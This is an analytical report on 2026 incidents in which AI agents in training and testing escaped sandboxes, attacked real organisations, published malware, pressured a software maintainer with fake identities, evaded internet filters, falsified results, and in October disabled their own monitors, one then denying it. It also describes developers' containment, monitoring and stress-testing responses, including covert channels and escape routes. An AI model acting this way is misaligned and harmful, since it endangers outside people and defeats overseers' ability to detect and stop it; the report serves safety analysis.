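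METR did not have time to check the labels in the table carefully. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had lied. Agents had also falsified some recorded results in about 7% of the transcripts, though the only cases METR saw were small, obvious tests. The broad findings about motives are still fairly reliable because they rest on many separate transcripts and on the messages themselves.

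The case also resembles the Super Mario example from Babcock and colleagues (2016), in which a system trained to get high scores keeps finding bugs until it reaches the internet. Their requirements for a container included protecting the logs and keeping separate experiments from communicating. OpenAI's sandboxes failed to do either, and disconnecting the cluster from the internet would not have fixed these failures.

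### Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations.

Irregular, a security testing company, supplied the test environment. In each test, Claude's goal was to find a flag in a fictional company's network. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the real internet by mistake, with nothing blocking access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

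In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malware in a public software library. The malware stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials it collected. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

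Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity tests that day and identified all three incidents the next day. By then, the oldest had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything either.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but rejected it, partly because it took the year on the systems' clocks, 2026, as proof of a simulation. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

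On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that one of the company's models had broken into a real website during a test (OpenAI, 2026, *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*). The test's target was fictional, but its name matched a real domain. Here too, the instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error allowed it.

### The UK institute's open test

In late July the UK's AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools during a test of what a capable attacker could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in which the agents had to break into a simulated network. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and none tried to break through. The boundary that failed was only a rule about which systems the agents could attack. Their instructions did not say how they could use the internet.

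In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not fully independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so these percentages may exaggerate the difference between the models.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used several fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. The agent was still trying to solve the test, and AISI had never told it to deceive anyone.

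Faulty instructions had led some agents to believe they could not solve the task within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains their behaviour, because agents with correct instructions sometimes did the same.

The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and AISI detected it on 28 July when a security alert flagged unusual data leaving its systems. The institute stopped the runs within about an hour. It found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being vigilant. It now requires a reason for each decision to grant internet access and is adding live monitoring.

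### The pauses in training and the September case

From July, both companies interrupted some of their training. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, along with models derived from it. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and test them with attacks, and it moved staff to security and alignment. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until restarting it on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

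The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, refers to a "temporary halt in AI training" at Anthropic. The company's own account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), describes a narrower pause of several weeks, covering only its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments.

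OpenAI also began requiring automated monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all training and testing with tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind is false, they must pause the activity. The company says its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It had such monitors in July, but they did not cover the tests involved.

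On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a software filter restricting its internet access and sent a query to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The agent was presumably looking for help with its task. OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

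OpenAI learned of the September case within five days, compared with weeks for the activity that began in May. A query to a chatbot also does far less damage than a break-in. But this agent was in training, so if the chatbot's answer had helped and OpenAI had not noticed, the training could have strengthened the habit of evading filters. Nakano and colleagues had raised this concern in 2021 with their Wikipedia example.

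### Signs of self-improvement or self-replication

None of the four cases looks like the start of an intelligence explosion or of a population of AIs that copy themselves. Anthropic states that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in any of its three incidents. OpenAI's summary of the Hugging Face attack describes agents collecting credentials, data and access, and mentions no attempt to copy a model's weights or train a new model. AISI's agents were trying to finish a test, and the September agent sent a query. The developers who paused training did so because agents had broken rules and got past barriers, which agents can do without becoming more intelligent.

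In the Hugging Face case, an agent whose computing budget was running low passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newer agent went on to direct hundreds of others. This is related to self-replication because the work continued beyond a single agent's run. But OpenAI had started both agents, along with tens of thousands of others for the same tests, so they had little need to copy themselves. The absence of self-replication is therefore weak evidence about what they would do if they needed it.

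Training also created an accidental feedback loop. The research model had trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and the internet. OpenAI found that sophisticated cheating and unauthorised communication increased over a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had reinforced the cheating. The agents' behaviour therefore helped shape their successors, though nothing suggests they intended this. The loop probably made the model more inclined to look for ways around restrictions, but it did not make the model better at designing AI systems.

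The agents' interest in shared credentials and infrastructure resembles the drive to acquire resources that Omohundro predicted. Their attitude to their own survival fits his theory less well. METR describes agents that agreed to experiments likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. One still had a large budget left, but it believed it could no longer pass and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Omohundro argued that an agent that wants to complete its task has reason to keep running, but that reason lasts only while the agent thinks it can still succeed.

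Mythos 5 needed an email account to publish its malicious software, so it first tried to get a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money to buy one, but all of them failed. It eventually found an email provider that did not require a phone number. Its failure to raise a small sum, despite being able to break into companies, fits the difficulty that models had with payments and identity checks in replication tests.

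### Engineering failure or misalignment

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, attributes such incidents mainly to engineering failures. Others attribute them to persistent systems pursuing the wrong goals, and expect these systems to defeat weak barriers more often as their abilities grow. If LeCun is right, developers can repair the barriers and carry on, but if the models are at fault, each repair may last only until an agent finds the next gap.

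The engineering explanation fits the Irregular cases well. A connection that should have been closed was open, and the instructions were false. Models from two competing developers then mistook real websites for fictional targets, which suggests that the tests they shared were the cause. Anthropic also considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

The setup also explains much of what happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, let them share a service that was connected to the internet, left its best monitors off and dismissed an alert. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding program could cut the rate at which it compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The comparison changed the setup but not the model, so it is strong evidence that the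 setup matters.

Bad engineering explains why the agents could get out, but not why they continued after writing that they had no permission, or why hundreds of them joined in. Anthropic says that when Claude continued to act against a system it knew was real, it assumed the system was part of the exercise. But Anthropic's account reports that rationalisation in only two of Opus 4.7's four runs. In AISI's test, some agents had a legitimate route to the solution and still targeted real people.

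The events of early July are the hardest to reconcile with the view that these incidents were engineering failures. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI closed the routes it had found, and by 8 July the agents had another. Each such flaw is an engineering failure that someone could in principle have found first, but the developer has to find every one, because a single missed flaw is enough for thousands of persistent agents to get through.

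A rough calculation shows how the two explanations combine. Suppose 20,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 86%

If better engineering cuts each agent's chance of escaping to a tenth, the chance that at least one escapes falls to about 18%. A more capable or persistent model could raise each agent's chance tenfold, which would make an escape almost certain. Once agents can share what they find, one agent's success may let all of them escape. Developers can therefore improve their barriers considerably and still face a higher risk of escape if they run more agents, or agents that search harder.

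However, more capable models do not necessarily break into more systems. The newest model in Anthropic's incidents was the only one that stopped, and some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part in an attack they were able to join. Whether a model searches for a way out depends on its training as well as its skill. OpenAI is now training its models to report impossible tasks, or stop safely, instead of continuing by any means.

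On the evidence so far, operational mistakes are enough to explain most of what happened at Irregular, though not Opus 4.7's decision to continue. The Hugging Face incident required both weak barriers and misaligned behaviour. Agents that respected the limits of their task would have stayed inside even an insecure sandbox. A real air gap would have kept the agents involved from reaching another company, though they could still have attacked OpenAI's own machines.

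Rerunning the same models under changed conditions would provide better evidence. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, search the training data for earlier examples and interview staff. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. If agents with solvable tasks and clear limits stayed within those limits even when they could get out, that would strongly support LeCun's reading. METR could not run such a test on the main model from the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to researchers.

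## October to December 2026: developers take training and testing offline

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their models' internet access before anyone had settled whether weak barriers or misaligned models were more to blame. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was ending live internet access in its internal evaluations. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it was training its frontier models without live internet access.

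### Anthropic's evaluations

In August, Anthropic had relied on narrower measures. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that checks an agent's actions in real time for unexpected internet access and for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment. If the classifier flags an action, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

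Such a classifier suits a sealed test, but an agent in a test that is meant to use the live web can do damage without escaping. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had carried out unintended actions on outside organisations, including some US government websites. The disclosure prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems, according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*.

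Anthropic's cutoff covers all of its internal evaluations, including those unrelated to hacking. The rule is blunt, but testers no longer have to predict which tasks might lead an agent to misuse a real website, a judgment they had gotten wrong before.

OpenAI's rule covers training and most evaluation. Together, the two companies have disconnected both stages, but each has announced a complete cutoff for only one of them.

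### OpenAI's reasons

Engadget quotes OpenAI as basing its decision on "the current state of alignment research, monitoring systems, and the security of internet infrastructure". A developer that could rely fully on any one of these could let its agents use the live web. Well-aligned agents wouldn't attack other people's systems, good monitors would stop agents that tried, and secure systems would withstand their attacks.

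A rough calculation shows how the three safeguards combine. Suppose one training attempt in 10,000 leads an agent to attack something outside, monitors fail to stop 10% of those attacks in time, and half of the targets are vulnerable. Ten million attempts would then produce 50 successful attacks. Making any one of the safeguards ten times better would reduce that to five. Disconnection, if it holds, would reduce it to zero even if none of them improved. The real risk is probably higher, because an agent willing to attack an outside system may also be willing to deceive the monitor.

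OpenAI described the danger as a capable, misaligned agent affecting outside systems, EdexLive reports. It did not give self-improvement or self-replication as a reason. The rule also guards against self-replication, because a model that copied itself onto a stranger's computer would be affecting an outside system, but the cases that led to the rule were break-ins and unauthorised messages.

OpenAI came closest to the older fear of rapid self-improvement on 18 November, when it wrote that the capabilities of frontier models were "rapidly accelerating" and that its ability to understand, align and secure them had to stay ahead. It gave this as its reason for pausing some training and holding back some models. For keeping training offline, it repeated the three reasons it had given in October.

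### A stored web and its gaps

In the offline world, agents keep their browsers and other tools but see only stored pages. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* reports that OpenAI also uses simulated versions of the internet. Agents may communicate only with other agents OpenAI has authorised, a limit that addresses the message board behind the Hugging Face attack.

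OpenAI was already using its offline world before the October announcement. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, the company says the agent that reached the internet on 20 September had found a way "outside of this offline world". The September case was therefore a failure of the new setup, which OpenAI kept and strengthened.

The agent's task that day was harmless. It had to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues, Diario TI reports. It used a misconfigured network service to reach the outside chatbot only after its own search tool had returned nothing useful and it had failed to reach ordinary search engines.

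A stored copy of the web is always incomplete, and missing pages can make an easy task impossible. Impossible tasks had also driven many of the agents in the Hugging Face case. If 2% of tasks depend on a page that the copy lacks, a million attempts will include 20,000 in which the agent has a reason to look outside the copy. Developers can reduce that number by checking that each task can be solved from the stored pages before using the task. The check takes work, but unlike another barrier, it removes a motive for escape.

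In response to the September case, OpenAI blocked the route in two independent layers and limited what the faulty service would accept. It also decided not to resume training the model involved.

### Connections that remain

OpenAI keeps links to its clusters for metrics, logging and authentication, so they are not air-gapped. The company considers complete isolation unfeasible for now, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that OpenAI's researchers also still run their experiments remotely. This requires a connection to send commands to the machines and get results back.

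In November, OpenAI described network and cloud perimeters that "cut the entire cluster off from the internet". This probably describes what the models can reach. The arrangement counts as a strict form of logical isolation that includes an offline copy of the web.

People outside the building need the remaining connections to see from logs that an agent is misbehaving and to stop it with remote commands. But services with some outside connection have repeatedly been the weak point. In July it was the service that supplied software packages, and in September the misconfigured network service. OpenAI's stress tests then found more routes to the internet through internal services that had kept limited outside connections.

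OpenAI now designs the boundary on the assumption that agents will attack it. EdexLive quotes the company as saying that the boundary must hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". This standard is much more demanding than preventing accidental escapes, and it means that each service with an outside connection needs as much protection as the sandbox itself.

### What the stress tests found

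While training was paused, OpenAI had teams of agents attack isolated copies of its own research systems. It used its models with the strongest hacking skills, which TechCentral.ie says included the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra Cyber. OpenAI gave the agents source code and details of the systems' configuration. Their goals included reaching an outside server, crossing an internal boundary, and passing information between environments that were supposed to be separate. The campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens.

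The agents found previously unknown software flaws as well as mistakes in OpenAI's configuration. Some combined several flaws to escape from their virtual machines. In one experiment, models in separate virtual machines exchanged made-up secrets through shared processor hardware, so cutting the network does not close every channel between agents.

In its summary, OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This wording does not rule out a route that is hard to use, or an easy one that sets off an alarm. The result is encouraging, but it depends on the monitors as well as the barriers to internet access.

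Some of the flaws were in software that many other organisations use. The agents found one in Brotli, a compression library developed by Google, that could let an attacker without an account run code on affected systems. Programmers had fixed the fault in February without realising that it was a security flaw, and had not released a new version. Corrected versions came out on 21 October, two days before OpenAI's announcement. This supports OpenAI's third ground, because Brotli is so widely used that a connected agent could have exploited the flaw on a great many computers.

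Diario TI reports that the agents found fewer flaws as the campaign went on. That may mean few remained, or that the agents were repeating the same kinds of search. One way to tell is to have two teams search separately and compare their lists. If each finds 20 flaws and 16 are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 20 ÷ 16 = 25. Together the teams have found 24, so about one is left. But the estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same flaws, which is likely if they use similar models.

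It also covers only the flaws that current models can find. OpenAI expects future models to find others, so it has reserved computing power for continuous testing and requires a simulated attack before each frontier training run. A new model may still be better at finding flaws than the older models that tested its container. This gap is largest when capability has just risen sharply. A developer can narrow it by using the new model to test the container again during the run.

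Outsiders have checked little of this. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but Diario TI notes that neither organisation had verified the repairs. Public records confirm that OpenAI contributed fixes to several open-source projects, but they can't show how well the whole arrangement works.

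### Watching agents in a closed environment

The September case showed that an alarm does little good if nobody acts on it quickly. OpenAI's security staff received a highest-priority alert less than 12 minutes after the agent got its first answer from the chatbot, and a reviewer took it up three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically, but the agent continued for nearly two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, according to Clubic.

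An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take about 90 actions in 15 minutes and about 900 in two and a half hours. The Chinese technology site ITHome reports that OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can halt output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop command. It works in the systems that run the models, so research teams don't have to build their own off switches. It can't shorten the time a person takes to decide, and in September most of the delay came after the reviewer had begun to look.

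On 30 October, OpenAI described a wider monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, probes first look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. Other models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full record of a task to decide whether a person should step in. The system covers all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as employees' use of Codex.

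OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through this system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. This was an easier test than a live attack, because the designers already knew what had happened when they built the system, and the recorded agents could not change their behaviour in response to it.

Agents may also interfere with monitoring from the inside. In early October, two OpenAI agents weakened their monitoring while doing internal programming work. A GPT-6.1 Sol agent switched off alerts to the security team, and a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor and then denied having removed an active one. OpenAI found that both had considered whether to keep the safeguards but took ordinary programming instructions as permission to weaken them.

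Clubic suggests that OpenAI withdrew network access because it lacked monitoring that could stop an agent in time. The September delay fits that explanation, but the October cases can't explain the original decision because the offline world already existed by then. They are better evidence that a closed environment still needs monitors that its agents can't alter. Babcock and colleagues had asked for much the same thing in 2016.

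### What isolation costs

UNN reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, was unsure whether the added security of a true air gap would justify the large sacrifice it would require of a company acting alone. He also pointed to the burden of stationing researchers at data centres.

An air gap could make people outside the company considerably safer, because it would have closed the routes agents used in July and September.

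His doubts about the cost are harder to answer. The anonymous OpenAI security engineer was tired of advice to unplug the models but considered secure sandboxing a tractable problem, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. OpenAI's compromise provides much of the benefit of an air gap at a far lower cost, but it is secure only if every remaining connection is set up correctly.

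Even the cheaper arrangement has slowed work. In August, OpenAI said that a significant number of tasks involving Astra would stay paused until it had moved them to stricter environments. It moved safety and alignment work first. The pause after the September case lasted 11 days, about 6% of a six-month development cycle. In November, the company acknowledged that its new requirements, isolation among them, slow its releases. None of these delays comes close to what Adler described, and some happen only once.

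A developer that takes precautions is at less of a disadvantage if its rivals do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI made their announcements within two weeks of each other, so neither is acting alone. But each chose a measure it could sustain even if the other did nothing, so the announcements aren't evidence that either would accept an air gap if the other did.

A government could remove the disadvantage by setting one rule for everyone. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, OpenAI asks governments to require frontier developers, and companies that host, deploy or use AI models, to secure the systems they control. This general duty would not settle whether developers must train offline. Compliance with a more specific duty would be easier to check, but the duty might soon be out of date.

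### Practice and tests without the real web

Dan Lahav is the chief executive of Irregular, whose misconfigured tests had let models onto the internet. He argues that some models need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet itself. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) quotes him as saying that testers who want to know what a model can do have to get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". Irregular has a commercial interest in such tests, but his argument doesn't depend on it. A developer may release a model with too few safeguards if the model looked harmless only because its test was too artificial.

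The realism of live access carries a risk. In the UK institute's test in July, agents deliberately given that access took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. At that rate, a developer that ran 10,000 such tests would be responsible for unauthorised actions in about 800 of them. Private networks of imitation companies avoid this risk and are good enough for many questions about hacking skill, because a software flaw is the same on a practice machine as on a real one.

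Offline tests are less suitable for finding out how a model treats real people. A model that realises it is in a simulation may behave better than it would outside, or worse, because it thinks nothing is at stake. Mythos 5 published its malware after convincing itself that it was in a simulation. A short live test with a few permitted sites, whose owners have agreed to take part, might reveal more about this than a large offline test, but it would need a person watching who could stop it immediately. OpenAI's statement that the internet isn't necessary for "most evaluation" doesn't rule out such tests, but Anthropic's rule for internal evaluations does.

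Training raises a related problem that has received less attention. Nothing an agent does to a website in an offline world harms anybody. If it submits a thousand careless forms, for example, no clerk has to read them. A model that learns to use the web only in an offline world might learn to act as if its actions online have no consequences, and products built on it might then behave the same way. No published experiment has tested this. Developers could guard against it by penalising offline conduct that would cause harm on a live site, but they would have to notice that conduct first.

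UNN notes that nobody yet knows how models trained on a stored web will perform compared with those trained on the live one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, some weeks after frontier reinforcement learning had resumed offline, so part of that model's training may have happened under the new rule. Its results can't settle the question, because OpenAI also changed much else between models. For a fair comparison, a developer would have to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the stored web and one with live pages, and then test both on sites that neither had seen. Training the second copy would require restoring the internet access that the developer has just removed.

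### Systems the rule leaves connected

Anyone can download a capable open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, and connect it to the internet. Keeping OpenAI's and Anthropic's unfinished models offline does not prevent this.

That is a reason not to expect too much from the October decisions, but a weak reason to reverse them. Since July, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report cited by Diario TI. Those organisations would have been better off if OpenAI had kept its agents off the internet, whatever other people's models were doing. The most capable models can also do more damage than those available for download, and their developers switch off safeguards in some tests. If open-weight models trail frontier models by a year, keeping the frontier models offline gives the owners of other computers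 about a year to prepare for agents of that ability.

The developers' own products are harder to keep offline. Many of OpenAI's models are meant to power agents such as Dots, which browse the web and run applications for customers, so once released they are exposed to the real web with all its flaws. OpenAI relies more on alignment at this stage, which is reasonable if alignment has improved since training. But a fault that occurs in one task in a million is easy to miss in testing and will occur often among millions of customers.

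ITHome reports that OpenAI employees who use a model before its release may give it wider access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that the risk rises at this stage, and watches mainly for agents that evade security limits or send sensitive data where they shouldn't.

AI also contributes most to improving AI at this stage. The two agents that weakened their monitors in early October were doing this kind of internal work.

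### The condition for reconnecting

OpenAI says its policy of training offline will last until improvements in its safeguards "justify broader internet access". As Engadget points out, the company hasn't explained what those improvements would look like.

OpenAI's three grounds suggest what the conditions for going back online would have to cover: how often its models attack outside systems, how quickly its monitors stop them, and how secure other people's computers are. OpenAI can measure the first two in tests, but it has far less control over the third. *AISN #78*, an August newsletter issue from the Center for AI Safety, argues that making computer security strong enough to contain AI reliably will probably take years, while AI capabilities advance much faster. If so, OpenAI will have to rely on the first two grounds or stay offline for years.

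OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposal is based on the safety cases used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in which an operator argues that the risk is acceptable and gives evidence for each step. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make the argument as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

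A safety case for reconnecting would be more convincing if OpenAI set its threshold in advance. It could, for example, require that outside testers go six months without finding a way to hide an agent's actions from the monitors. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether a later decision to reconnect reflects better safeguards or pressure from competitors. OpenAI's internal safety group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it, but both belong to the organisation that would gain from working faster once reconnected.

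On 18 November, OpenAI's frontier training was still offline. The company said that the Hugging Face attack had shown why it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and that it now monitored all internal use of frontier models with tools.
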